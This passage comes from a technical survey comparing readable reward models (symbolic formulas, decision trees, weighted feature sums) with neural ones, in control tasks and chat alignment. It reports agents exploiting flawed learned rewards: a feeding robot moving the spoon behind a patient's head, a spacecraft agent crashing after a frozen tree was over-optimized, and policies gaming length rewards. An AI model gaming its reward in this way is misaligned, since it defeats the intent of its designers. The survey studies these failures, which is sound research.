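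A policy only compares the states it can reach next, and their values are often nearly equal. If two such states are worth −5.00 and −5.02, an error of 0.03 can reverse their order, even though it is tiny compared with the range of values over the whole task. Adding 20 to every value, however, changes no decision, but with γ = 0.95 it changes the Bellman error by 1 in every state. Selecting formulas by how well their policies perform in simulation avoids this problem. For a chatbot's reward model, the equivalent would be to train a policy on every candidate formula and have people judge the results, which would be very expensive.

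### Reading a value formula

The 2019 version gives a formula that value iteration found for the pendulum. Below, θ is the pendulum's angle in radians (π is upright) and ω is its angular velocity. The letters A to E stand for longer expressions.

```
A = 10ω − 12θ + 47
B = 0.043ω − 3.5θ + 11
C = 0.3ω + 0.2θ − 0.5
D = 14ω + 1.2θ − 10
E = 0.091ω − 2.9θ + 7.8 + 0.5√((0.091ω − 2.9θ + 8.3)² + 1)

V = 23 − 4.6θ − 0.00071ω
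    + 11(0.1θ − 1.5)³ − 0.0098(0.4θ + 0.1ω − 1.1)⁶
    + 0.000017AB³ − 0.0000082B³C³ − 0.055BC − 0.00013DE
    + 11√((0.6θ + 0.063ω − 1.7)² + 1)
    + 0.3√((1.1θ + 0.4ω − 3.3)² + 1)
    − 1.7√((3.6θ + 0.4ω − 11)² + 1)
    − 2√((θ − 3.1)² + 1)
    + 0.0000087√(A²B⁶ + 1) + √(0.0039B²C² + 1)
    + 0.000065√(D²E² + 1)
```

Anyone with a calculator can work out the formula's values. With the printed constants, the formula gives a pendulum at rest a value of about −1.1 when upright and about −13.7 when hanging. The correct value for upright is 0, because the reward is minus the distance from upright and a balanced pendulum therefore gets a reward of 0 at every step.

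A few terms are easy to interpret. The term −2√((θ − 3.1)² + 1) is highest when the pendulum is upright. The term above it is highest when 3.6θ + 0.4ω = 11, which describes a pendulum that is away from upright and swinging toward it. The formula also shows that the sixth-power terms dominate at speeds far beyond the training data. Their sum is negative, so the value falls steeply and does not steer the policy toward such speeds.

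The permitted operators are addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares, cubes and a function whose graph is a gently bent line. Without sine or cosine, the formula can't repeat with every full turn as the pendulum does. It gives values of about −13.7 at angle 0 and −10.8 at 2π, although both angles are the same hanging position. Some of that gap may come from rounding in the printed constants, since changing the 0.1 in the cubed term to 0.11 moves the upright value by 1.4.

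The formula would be hard to edit. Its upright value of −1.1 is the sum of 23, −18.3, −14.5, 11.2 and several smaller terms, which nearly cancel, so changing any large term would disrupt the cancellation. The paper's conclusion calls such formulas human-readable, which is true in the sense that a person can compute and analyze them, but most of the terms have no meaning on their own.

For the pendulum, the formula has 100 constants, the grid model has 961, and two neural value models from other work on such tasks have 3,791 and 122,101. For the steel ball, the formula has 77 constants and the networks have 3,941 and 123,001. According to the abstract, the symbolic method outperforms the neural one, but the 2019 comparison includes only these parameter counts and no control scores for the networks. The pendulum formulas performed slightly worse than the grid model, with a typical total reward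 of −10.0 compared with −9.3, though one formula also controlled a real pendulum almost optimally. On the steel ball, the formula reached the goal by a poorer route than the grid model did. On the double pendulum, the best formulas did much better than the grid model, but each run took about 24 hours on a desktop computer.

### Rewards evolved from game scores

The value formulas above all depend on a reward that somebody had already specified. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh, Khadka et al., 2020) uses symbolic regression to find the reward itself. Its method, LISR, is for tasks where the agent learns how well it did only at the end of an episode. That signal gives little guidance about individual moves, so LISR evolves formulas that score every step.

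LISR maintains 50 neural policies in two groups. Policies in one group change by random mutation and crossover. Each policy in the other group learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from its own reward formula, a tree with at most three layers of operations. All the policies pool their experience. After each generation, LISR ranks the policies by their true total score, keeps the formulas that trained the best ones, and breeds new formulas from them.

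The researchers compared LISR with evolution alone, with symbolic rewards alone, and with Curiosity, a method whose neural reward model favors states that the agent predicts badly. Curiosity also received the environment's own step-by-step reward, which LISR did not. On four simulated walking and swimming robots, with five training runs each, LISR clearly beat evolution alone on three and learned slightly more slowly on the fourth. Symbolic rewards alone and Curiosity both failed on all four. LISR came first on three of four games and tied with Curiosity on the other, Catcher. Symbolic rewards alone reached the maximum score on the simple games Catcher and PixelCopter. In simulated football, LISR did as well as IMPALA, a standard method that used the step-by-step reward, when the goal was empty, but IMPALA did better in a harder drill with three attackers, a defender and a goalkeeper. Sheikh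 and colleagues report these results as learning curves without a table of scores, and they acknowledge that LISR needs far more experience than standard methods.

Sheikh and colleagues print one evolved reward in full, for PixelCopter, in which a helicopter has to fly past blocks without touching the floor or ceiling. The reward's eight inputs are the agent's action and seven measurements of position, distance and speed. It uses 22 operations, whereas Curiosity's reward module has 5,634 parameters. They describe the reward as resembling a classical rule and relying on trigonometric functions of position, but they don't claim that it is interpretable.

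Working through the code by hand gives a different picture. The last line returns the smaller of two numbers, a tenth of the action and a flag z. The flag is 1 if two intermediate quantities are equal and 0 otherwise. One of these quantities is either the square of the action or a number no smaller than 0.1, so it is never negative. The other is minus an absolute value, so it is never positive. They can be equal only if both are zero, which requires the action to be 0, and then the code returns the smaller of 0 and 1, which is 0. In every other case z is 0. The 22 operations therefore reduce to

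reward = min(action / 10, 0)

The blocks, floor and ceiling have no effect. If the game numbers its actions from 0, as is usual, the reward is zero in every state and a policy can't learn from it.

This doesn't undo the benchmark results, since other evolved formulas may have been informative, but it makes the formulas' role uncertain. LISR selects policies by their true scores, so a good policy can emerge even if its reward formula does nothing. A comparison with policies trained on random or constant rewards would separate the effect of the formulas from the effect of selection, but none of the three baselines does this. Because the reward was readable, a few minutes of algebra exposed a fault that nobody could have found by inspecting 5,634 network weights. The fault was still easy to miss for anyone who only looked at which variables appeared in the code.

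### Rewards fitted to human sketches

*Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* starts from human judgments, which brings it closer to the reward models used for chatbots. People watch a recording of a robot and sketch a curve of how well it is doing over time. AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program, then looks for a formula that predicts the sketched reward from the robot's state. It first fits a neural network to the data and uses the network's symmetries to combine variables, for example by replacing two positions with their difference. A person chooses one of the three most accurate formulas and can edit it before training begins. The baseline was a neural network with three layers of 128 units, fitted to the same data.

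The first tests used known rewards in mazes, with no human labels. When the true reward was minus the distance to the goal, AI Feynman recovered it. When the reward was e^(−distance), it returned this instead for a point moving through a large maze:

0.1e^(cos(x₀ − x₂) + cos(x₁ − x₃))

The agent is at (x₀, x₁) and the goal at (x₂, x₃). The formula had small errors on most of a million random test inputs, and policies trained on it did about as well as those trained on the true reward, with less variation between runs. The proposed explanation is that the formula falls off more gently and so guides the agent from farther away. But because cosines repeat, the formula gives 0.74 both at the goal and at a point 2π (about 6.3 units) to one side, where the true reward is 0.002. In a maze wide enough to contain such a point, a policy could collect the full reward in the wrong place. The training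 method in these tests kept policies close to the actions in a fixed dataset, which limited their chance of finding such a point. Someone who knows that cosines repeat could spot the problem without running anything, and replacing the cosines before training would remove it.

Four people then labeled recordings of a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, push a block or slide a puck to a target. They labeled fewer than 10% of the states in a typical recording, and the software filled in the rest by linear interpolation. The dataset contains about two million labeled steps, but each formula came from a small sample. The true reward in all three tasks is minus the distance to the target. In the table, x₀ to x₂ are the coordinates of the hand or object, x₃ to x₅ are those of the target, and c is a constant.

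| Task | Labeled steps used | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2,500 | arccos(0.5 + c(x₀/(x₂ − x₅ + x₃) + x₁ − x₄)) |
| Reach | 10,000 | Distance to the target |
| Push | 1,000 | −abs(x₁ − x₄) + sin(1/cos(x₀ + x₂ − x₃ + x₅)) |
| Push | 5,000 | Distance to the target |
| Slide | 1,000 | Distance to the target |
| Slide | 3,000 | −23((x₀ − x₅ + x₂ − x₃)(x₁ − x₄))² |

The larger samples included earlier and clumsier attempts by the robot, so their labels were noisier. They led to the right formula for reaching and pushing, but no longer for sliding. The paper interprets the last formula for sliding as evidence that the labelers cared most about the y-coordinate, since the puck has farthest to travel in that direction. A more serious defect is that the formula multiplies two errors together, so it gives the highest possible reward, zero, whenever either error is zero. A policy that matches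 the y-coordinate gets this reward wherever it leaves the puck along the other two axes. Policies trained on this formula still beat those trained on the neural reward model but fell short of those trained on the true reward.

The wrong formula for pushing produced better policies than the true reward did, though it is odd: it contains a sine that oscillates ever faster as the cosine inside it nears zero. The wrong formula for reaching did worse than the true reward and about as well as the network. Its arccosine is undefined whenever its argument is outside the range from −1 to 1, which can easily happen because one term in the argument divides by a difference that may be close to zero.

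Neither method learned anything useful from the full set of recordings. More than a fifth of the steps from the first quarter of training had constant labels, because the robot was flailing or standing still and the labelers couldn't say which failure was worse. A reward model needs to distinguish between bad states when training starts, and neither a formula nor a network can recover distinctions the labelers didn't make.

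### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Readable rewards can also come from expert demonstrations. Inferring a reward from behavior, called inverse reinforcement learning, is ambiguous because many rewards explain the same behavior, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which any behavior is optimal. Symbolic versions reduce the ambiguity by having an engineer write most of the reward in advance. The engineer might write a program that rewards picking up a key and opening a door and penalizes dropping the key, but leave each amount blank. An algorithm then looks for amounts under which the expert's behavior scores higher than other behavior. The engineer can also impose constraints, such as a larger reward for opening the door than for picking up the key.

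A reward program written by an engineer is easier to audit than the formulas for sliding a puck or flying a helicopter, because a person chose every term for a reason. But the algorithm can't find a consideration that the engineer left out. Language models can now draft reward code too, which saves the engineer some work.

### Why the successes involve few variables

In Kubalík and colleagues' method, the number of training states grows quickly with the number of variables. The double pendulum has four variables, and a grid with 11 points for each gave 14,641 states. Ten variables would need about 26 billion. With more variables, the search also has more ways to combine its inputs, so it finds good formulas less often. It succeeded in 28 runs on the pendulum but only four on the double pendulum. Kubalík and colleagues nevertheless predict in the 2019 version that formulas will have their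 greatest advantage over numerical methods in high dimensions, because a formula doesn't have to store a number for every region of the state space. The double pendulum results offer some support, since the grid model also did badly there, but four variables are still very few.

A reward function can be simple even when the value function for the same system must be complex. One of the maze tasks used a simulated ant with eight joints, and the true reward depended only on the positions of the ant and the goal. A value model would also have to reflect whether the ant was upright, how its legs were placed and how fast each was moving, since these affect how soon it reaches the goal. For many complicated machines, it is therefore realistic to use a formula for the reward while a neural network represents the value function. LISR takes this approach, using formulas for rewards and neural networks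 for values and policies.

The three value methods also need a model of how the system moves, because they compute the next state for every action. Textbooks give the equations for a pendulum, but other machines might need symbolic regression, which *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) applies to recorded robot motion. A reader could then check both the predicted movement and the value that depends on it, although errors in the prediction would carry over into the value. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) instead uses a neural value model to search for formulas. The network helps choose which symbol to add next. When a finished formula misses its target, the method treats the formula's actual output as if it had been the target, so that the network can learn from the attempt.

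Formulas are much harder to apply to images. Even an 84 × 84 grayscale image has 7,056 inputs, and no single pixel has a stable meaning. If the helicopter in PixelCopter moves slightly to the right, many pixels change while the value of the state may barely change. A formula over pixels would first have to locate the helicopter, and a short algebraic expression can't do that reliably. The evolved PixelCopter reward avoided this problem because it received positions and distances directly. With a real camera, a neural network would usually have to extract them from the images first, and a policy might earn a high reward by causing errors in the network's estimate of the helicopter's position.

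## Decision trees against neural networks in an aircraft simulator

Few of the experiments on control tasks compare a readable reward model with a neural one under equal conditions. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) made this comparison using decision trees in *Reward Learning with Trees*, on problems with many more inputs than a pendulum has. They trained agents to fly a fast jet in a simulator, some with reward trees and others with neural reward models, using the same tasks, learning algorithm and number of comparisons. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) presents the experiment again for aerospace engineers, who have a practical interest in it because expert pilots can recognize good handling but can't always explain it.

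### Growing a tree from comparisons

A reward tree sorts each moment of a flight into a leaf and gives every moment in that leaf the same reward. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can't set the tree's rules because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no predictions. Bewley and colleagues instead build the tree in four steps.

They first fit the Bradley–Terry model to the recorded preferences to estimate the return, or total reward, of each flight.

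The method then has to turn these returns into rewards for single timesteps. The rater judged whole flights, so the ratings don't show which moments made a flight good. The method spreads each return evenly over the flight's timesteps and gives each leaf the average reward of the timesteps inside it. For example, if three flights of 20 steps have returns of 40, 20 and 10, their rewards per step are 2, 1 and 0.5. A leaf that contains four steps from the first flight, two from the second and three from the third gets a reward of (4 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 9, or about 1.28. A leaf therefore gets a high reward when its timesteps come from good flights, even if those timesteps had nothing to do with why the flights were good.

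The tree grows from a single leaf. At each step the algorithm tries splitting every leaf on every feature, at every threshold halfway between two neighboring values in the data. It keeps the split that results in the fewest wrongly predicted preferences, and it stops when no single split reduces that number or the tree reaches 100 leaves. An older version chose splits that made the returns within each leaf as similar as possible, as ordinary regression trees do. That criterion is faster to compute but only loosely related to predicting preferences.

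Finally, the algorithm prunes the tree by removing rules one at a time until a single leaf remains. It then picks the tree from this sequence with the lowest error after adding 0.005 per leaf. If the error is the share of preferences predicted wrongly, as in the researchers' plots, a leaf must correct about five preferences in every 1,000 to stay in the tree. The finished trees had around 20 leaves.

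### Three tasks with known rewards

In each task, the agent flies one jet in relation to another. In Follow, it must turn around and settle onto the other jet's straight path. In Chase, the other jet turns at random, and the agent must keep it in view at a set distance without flying too low. In Land, the other jet only marks the ideal landing position on a runway. Flights last at most 20 or 25 steps of about a second each. The researchers took advice from aerospace engineers in choosing 30 features to describe each step, including distance, altitude, roll and g-force.

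A program called an oracle took the place of human raters. It computed the true reward of two flights and preferred the one with the higher total. For Chase, the true reward at each step is

−(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × |roll| + 100 if altitude is below 50)

The line-of-sight error is the angle between the jet's nose and the direction of its target. The reward for Follow is a weighted sum of three features. The reward for Land has 15 terms, four of which are penalties that switch on at a threshold.

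The agents plan their actions. A network trained in advance predicts how the jet will respond, and the planner searches for the actions that would earn the most reward over the next ten steps. The oracle compares each new flight with some earlier ones, and the algorithm then updates the reward model. Each run used 1,000 preferences over 200 flights, with ten runs for each task and type of model. The neural baseline had three layers of 256 units and learned by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss. The tree grows by minimizing the number of wrong predictions, so the two models differ in fitting procedure as well as form.

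To score the results, Bewley and colleagues measured how much true reward an agent loses by learning from a fitted model:

oracle regret ratio = (return using the true reward − return using the fitted model) / (return using the true reward − return of a random policy)

All returns are measured by the true reward. If agents average −100 when they use the true reward, −125 when they use a fitted model and −600 when they act at random, the ratio is 25 / 500, or 0.05. A ratio of 0 means the fitted model was as useful as the true reward, and a ratio of 1 means it was no better than acting at random. The table gives the median of the ten runs, with the best run in parentheses.

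| Task | Network | Tree | Tree with the older splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

Some ratios are negative, which means agents did better with a fitted model than with the true reward. This can happen because the planner is imperfect. A fitted model that gives credit for useful intermediate steps may guide it better than the true reward does.

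The networks had the better median on every task, but their lead shrank from 0.120 on Follow to 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land as the true reward became less linear. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the two trends are connected but say that confirming this would take more experiments, since three tasks can differ in many ways. The connection is plausible because a tree can only approximate a steady slope in steps. But the true reward for Follow is an exact weighted sum of features on the list, so a linear model with three weights could have matched it perfectly and would have been easier to read than a tree. The researchers didn't test a linear model because they considered such models too limited for complex tasks. The result on Follow is therefore stronger evidence against trees than against readable models in general.

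On Follow and Land, the trees predicted more of the preferences correctly than the networks did, but led to worse policies. This may be partly because the researchers measured accuracy on the same preferences they had used to fit the models, and the tree algorithm directly minimizes the number of wrong predictions. When they compared each model's scores with the true reward on a separate set of flights, the networks did as well as the trees or somewhat better. A planner also adds up rewards over several steps, so the differences between rewards need to be about the right size as well as in the right direction.

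Both kinds of model performed well with noisy or limited data. Performance didn't drop much until the oracle gave the wrong answer about 20% of the time, and using only a quarter of the preferences or flights did little harm. On most measures the gap between networks and trees narrowed as the data got worse, though these tests had only five runs each. In plots of the flights, the best tree's agents on Follow were almost indistinguishable from the best network's, despite the difference in their ratios.

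### Reading a tree with 17 leaves

Trees perform somewhat worse than neural networks, so the case for them depends on what a person can learn by reading one. Bewley and colleagues examined the best of the ten Chase trees, which had a regret ratio of −0.011. It has 17 leaves, and its rewards correlated at 0.90 with the true rewards over the flights in its training run.

The tree uses all four features of the true reward, broadly in the right direction, and includes the altitude limit of 50. Agents trained on it broke the limit in only eight of 500 flights. The researchers could also trace why the tree correctly gives low flight a low reward, and a reader can see how few flights support that rule. In the part of the tree they examined, the low-altitude leaf contains 30 timesteps from just four flights. The data include 49 comparisons between one of these flights and a flight that entered the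 neighboring leaf instead, and the oracle preferred the higher flight every time.

The tree also seems to have a gap. Leaf 16 mixes ordinary moments with several that have a very low true reward, and the researchers think another altitude rule might separate them. If so, a jet in that branch can fly too low without losing any reward. A reader who stopped at the existing altitude rule would miss this.

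The tree has no rule for the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so its distance rules treat a jet 43 units from its target the same as one 20 units away or one about to collide. The true reward is 23 points per step lower at 43 units than at 20, nearly a quarter of the penalty for flying too low. Bewley and colleagues suspect that too few of the preferences depended on this difference. Growing the tree one threshold at a time may also have contributed, because rewarding a band of distances around 20 requires two.

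They suggest choosing comparisons actively, so that the rater sees pairs that would settle such questions. *CRED* (2026) reports a test of active selection in which 25 people received instructions defining the true reward and then compared robot behaviors. On a tabletop task, its method recovered rewards that had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two baselines. This supports the idea that better-chosen comparisons can reveal details that random ones miss, although the test did not involve reward trees.

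The oddest part of the Chase tree is leaf 13, which contains a single timestep from flight 77. The jet was in a poor position, more than 73 units from its target. But flight 77 was the eighth best of the 200, and the method spread its return evenly across its timesteps, so the leaf's reward is higher than the position deserves. An agent that found a way to stay in leaf 13 would keep collecting that reward. A person can trace the problem to one flight and merge the leaf with its neighbor. A similar fault in a network would be very hard to trace and fix.

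The researchers already knew the true reward when they did this audit. Someone with only the pilots' judgments could still have noticed that leaf 13 rested on one timestep, but they would have had to know that distance mattered to notice that a rule about it was missing.

### Causal confusion and the size of the model

The Chase tree also contains features that the true reward does not include. For example, it penalizes the jet for moving away from its target, which may even have helped by guiding the agent toward it. Bewley and colleagues see these extra features as a sign of causal confusion, which in reward learning means that a model relies on something that only correlated with good behavior in the data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the same problem reward confusion.

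*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in neural reward models for simulated robots. For each task, a program labeled 52,326 pairs of recordings according to the true reward. The table shows how often the resulting reward models ranked new pairs correctly and how often agents then succeeded at the task.

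| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the fitted reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most of the recorded attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps improving after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The fitted reward averaged 45.0 for this behavior and only 3.4 for competent reaching, so the fault was in the reward model, not in the policy's training.

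This work gives mixed evidence on whether models should have less capacity, meaning less ability to fit complicated patterns. Bewley and colleagues cite it as a reason to prune, on the grounds that a model with less capacity is less prone to causal confusion. With the smallest datasets, larger networks led to worse policies. With the largest dataset, policies for the feeding task improved steadily as the network grew, while those for reaching improved and then fell below their starting level. Tien and colleagues also measured how far two of the networks were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards are equivalent. Extra capacity brought the larger network closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 compared with 0.233), but that network was farther away on the states that agents reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 compared with 0.598).

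These tests compared networks with other networks, so they can't show that a small tree is safer than a large network. Pruning limits how many irrelevant features a tree can use, but a single wrong rule near the top can mislead a policy.

The choice of features had clearer effects. Removing irrelevant features improved the reaching policies almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help with feeding, where the confusion involved a relevant feature. Leaving out a relevant feature could sharply reduce success. In a separate feeding test, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model received information about the food and 4% when it did not, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. For scratching, more data and larger networks didn't solve the problem, but adding a ready-made feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred helped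 greatly.

The aircraft experiment was easier in this respect because its 30 features covered everything in the true rewards, often in a convenient form such as the line-of-sight error. A reward model only had to pick out the right ones. Designers who work from pilots' opinions would have no guarantee that their features covered everything relevant.

Label errors also did more damage in the robot experiments. In one setting, a simulated rater mislabeled fewer than 3% of the pairs, and policies seemed to get worse as the amount of data grew. This may be because Tien and colleagues used fixed sets of recordings, while the oracle in the aircraft experiments kept comparing the agents' latest flights, so it could correct a mistaken reward.

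### Trees with human raters

Before the aircraft experiment, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) tested the older version of the method with people. In an online survey, 62 participants each compared ten pairs of recordings for each of four simulated tasks. The resulting trees worked well for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, where agents did only slightly worse than with trees fitted to an oracle's preferences. They failed for a maze and for a car that had to drive around obstacles to a goal.

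Bewley and Lecue could read the faulty rules directly from the car's tree, but agents trained on it still often ignored the goal. Some rules penalized leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting position, and others rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so it reached goals on that side more easily, and most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. Successful cars had also often turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while many failed ones had driven straight at the goal and become stuck. Spreading each return evenly over time turned these coincidences into rewards.

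One author then gave feedback while an agent was learning. After 100 episodes the feedback stopped and the tree stayed fixed while training continued. On both the maze and the spacecraft, the agent's score from the tree stayed high, but its true performance gradually fell. The spacecraft's tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. The agent had over-optimized a readable model, even though the optimizer was not unusually powerful. Bewley and Lecue then spread about the same number of comparisons over 300 episodes for the maze and 190 for the spacecraft. The new spacecraft tree penalized fast descent, and performance no longer dropped on either task. The size of the effect is uncertain because each setting had one person and one run, but the rise and fall resembles what Gao and colleagues measured in neural reward models.

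The aircraft experiment did little to test this weakness. Its planner considered about 200 sequences of actions for each decision, in ten rounds of 20, and new preferences arrived throughout the run. Nobody froze a finished tree and had a stronger optimizer search for faults such as leaf 13.

### Trees that learn their own features

A reward tree can work without hand-chosen features. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) replaced hard thresholds with probabilities. Each rule computes a weighted sum of the input's values and sends the input left or right with a probability that depends on that sum, so gradient descent can train the whole tree from preferences. The reward can be either a "soft" average over all the leaves or the "hard" value of the most likely leaf. Only the hard version lets a person trace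 a score to a few decisions.

Their first test was CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track. A program labeled recordings of random behavior, in which the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. Plots of the tree's three rules showed that it scored states mainly by the pole's angle and had no clear limit on the cart's position. Agents trained on the tree balanced the pole for the full 200 steps from the usual starting position, so their performance there did not reveal the fault. When the cart started near the edge of the track, agents typically scored about 8 when trained on trees and 9 when trained on neural reward models, compared with 185 when trained on the true reward. The tree generalized no better than the network, but the researchers could see its fault in the plots before training an agent.

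The same pattern appeared in Beam Rider, an Atari game about shooting enemy ships. The screen flashes yellow both when a ship explodes and when the player loses a life, and the tree gave no reward for states with the flash. Kalra and Brown found this by looking at the frames that each rule sent to its left or right branch. Agents trained on either the tree or a neural reward model moved to the edge of the screen and never fired.

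The trees performed worse and were harder to read when they worked from pixels. On Beam Rider the best tree had a typical score of 95, against 255 for the network, and on Breakout it scored 29 against 49. These tree scores came from soft rewards, which blend all the leaves. Each rule was a small neural network over the pixels, so a person could only guess from example frames what it responded to.

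## Short formulas that score chat replies from measured features

A formula can score a chat reply only after a person or program has turned the text into numbers, whereas a jet's altitude, speed and distance are already measured. Ordinary software can count words and repeated phrases, and anyone can check the counts, but they are weak measures of quality. A language model can grade a reply for accuracy or tone, which matter more, but nobody can recompute its grades by hand. Three designs from 2023 and 2024 tried these options with language models that are now several generations old. People chose the structure of each formula and at most fitted its weights, so none of the designs used symbolic regression.

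### Counting words and measuring relevance

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, looked for a formula that could replace the neural reward model during training. They started with length, which neural reward models tend to favor, and added features to deal with the problems it caused. They ended up with four:

L = number of words in the reply / 100

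U = number of different three-word sequences / total number of three-word sequences

Q = similarity between the reply and the question

A = similarity between the reply and a reference answer

L and U need only counting. For Q and A, a small neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the dot product of two lists. GPT-4 also sorted the questions into open-ended ones, such as how to make a good first impression, and closed-ended ones, such as how many films there are in a series. The final formula is

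open-ended question: reward = L × U × Q

closed-ended question: reward = U × A, with A rescaled to the range of L

A 200-word reply with no repeated sequences and a relevance of 0.8 scores 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6. Multiplying the features worked better than adding them, probably in part because a long reply with almost no relevance then scores almost nothing.

Kim and Seo trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against four versions of the formula, using PPO and two sets of prompts. Every 500 steps, they compared the formula's score with that of a 34-billion-parameter neural reward model, their gold standard. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the gold score rose whenever the formula's score did. Before this training, the model's replies averaged 126 tokens.

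| Reward | Rank correlation with gold, first prompt set | Rank correlation with gold, second prompt set | Average reply length in tokens, first prompt set |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | −0.66 | −0.58 | 351 |
| L × U | 0.05 | 0.63 | 285 |
| L × U × Q | 0.86 | 0.86 | 305 |
| Full formula | 0.99 | 0.97 | 243 |

Rewarding length alone led to over-optimization. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the replies grew longer and more repetitive. With the full formula, the gold score kept rising.

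However, the full formula was poor at judging existing replies. The next table gives its accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Guessing scores 50% on RewardBench. The table also shows how the trained policies' replies fared when GPT-4 compared them to a fixed set of replies, and how the policies scored on other language tasks.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on RewardBench | Win rate, first prompt set | Win rate, second prompt set | Other tasks, second prompt set |
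|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 15.9% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Full formula | 59.5% | 23.4% | 37.2% | 34.9 |
| Neural, 13 billion parameters | 70.6% | 28.0% | 34.1% | 28.8 |
| Neural, 34 billion parameters (gold) | 85.1% | 29.1% | 44.0% | 17.3 |

The formula ranked 80% of ordinary chat comparisons correctly but only 57% of those that involved reasoning, compared with 91% for the gold model. Even so, on the second prompt set, training on the formula produced a better policy than training on the smaller neural model. It also preserved the policy's other abilities, whereas training on the gold model cut them by half. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy alone doesn't make a reward model effective for training.

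The formula's success comes partly from the reference answers, which show what a good answer to a closed-ended question looks like. The formula can't score replies to such questions without them. When Kim and Seo assigned the question types at random, the win rate on the second prompt set fell from 37.2% to 34.8% and the score on other tasks fell from 34.9 to 28.4. They also developed the formula by checking the gold score on the same 805 prompts they used to report its success, so the near-perfect correlations may be somewhat inflated.

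No term in the formula for open-ended questions measures truth, so a false reply can score as well as a true one of the same length and relevance. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with a stronger 13-billion-parameter policy, the gold score leveled off after about 2,000 steps. A formula like this can probably teach a weak model to write full, relevant answers, but it does little to improve one that already does.

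### Grades from a language model

The second design replaces counts with grades. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, chose 13 qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy, readability and level of detail. For each one, a language model reads the question and the reply and returns a number from 1 to 10. The reply's length serves as a fourteenth feature. After rescaling every feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the researchers compute

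score = λ₁ × feature₁ + λ₂ × feature₂ + … + λ₁₄ × feature₁₄

Logistic regression finds the weights λ that best predict which of two replies people preferred. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum as the score.

With GPT-3.5 as the grader, the largest weights went to helpfulness (0.246), sufficient detail (0.235) and factual accuracy (0.187). Other weights are misleading. The "biased" feature has a positive weight because its scale runs from 1 ("very biased") to 10 ("not biased at all"). With Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, as the grader, relevance has a weight of −0.056. When features overlap, regression can give one of them a negative weight to offset what the others already add to the score, so this weight doesn't mean people prefer irrelevant replies. Making it positive could make the formula less accurate.

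Go and colleagues compared these formulas with a neural reward model built on the same Flan-T5-XL and trained on the same comparisons. They measured the quality of the replies each model selected, not its accuracy on pairs. Each model picked the best of 16 replies, and Claude 2 compared the pick with a random reply from the same 16. They used two datasets, one of conversations with an AI assistant and one of posts from online forums.

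| Reward model | Win rate, assistant | Win rate, forum |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with GPT-3.5 grades | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Formula with Flan-T5 grades | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Neural, same data | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Neural, larger datasets | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The standard errors are about 3 to 6 points, and the GPT-3.5 figures come from a single trial. The formula with Flan-T5 grades clearly beat the neural model on the assistant data, but its lead on the forum data could easily be due to chance. A neural model trained on more data matched the best formula on the assistant data, so the formulas' main advantage is needing few comparisons. Two formulas fitted to separate samples agreed closely once each sample had more than about 500 comparisons, whereas neural models fitted to small samples disagreed widely.

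Most of the improvement over the neural reward model may come from asking a language model a single question, rather than from the formula. When Go and colleagues used only Flan-T5's grade for helpfulness, the win rate on the assistant data was 70.7%, compared with 75.4% for six features and 74.2% for all 14. The extra gain from the other features is about the size of the standard errors.

### Over-optimizing a weighted sum

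Go and colleagues used the gold-and-proxy method of Gao and colleagues to test whether formulas resist over-optimization. For each dataset, the gold standard was a neural model trained on more data than the proxies. They fitted three proxies to its labels, one neural model and two formulas. A 780-million-parameter language model then wrote n replies to each of 100 new prompts, with n as high as 256, and each proxy picked the reply it scored highest.

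The gap between the proxy and gold scores widened for every proxy as n grew, but for the formulas it was smaller and appeared at larger n. The table gives the rank correlation between the average proxy and gold scores as n increased.

| Proxy | Assistant data | Forum data |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with GPT-3.5 grades | 0.997 | 0.981 |
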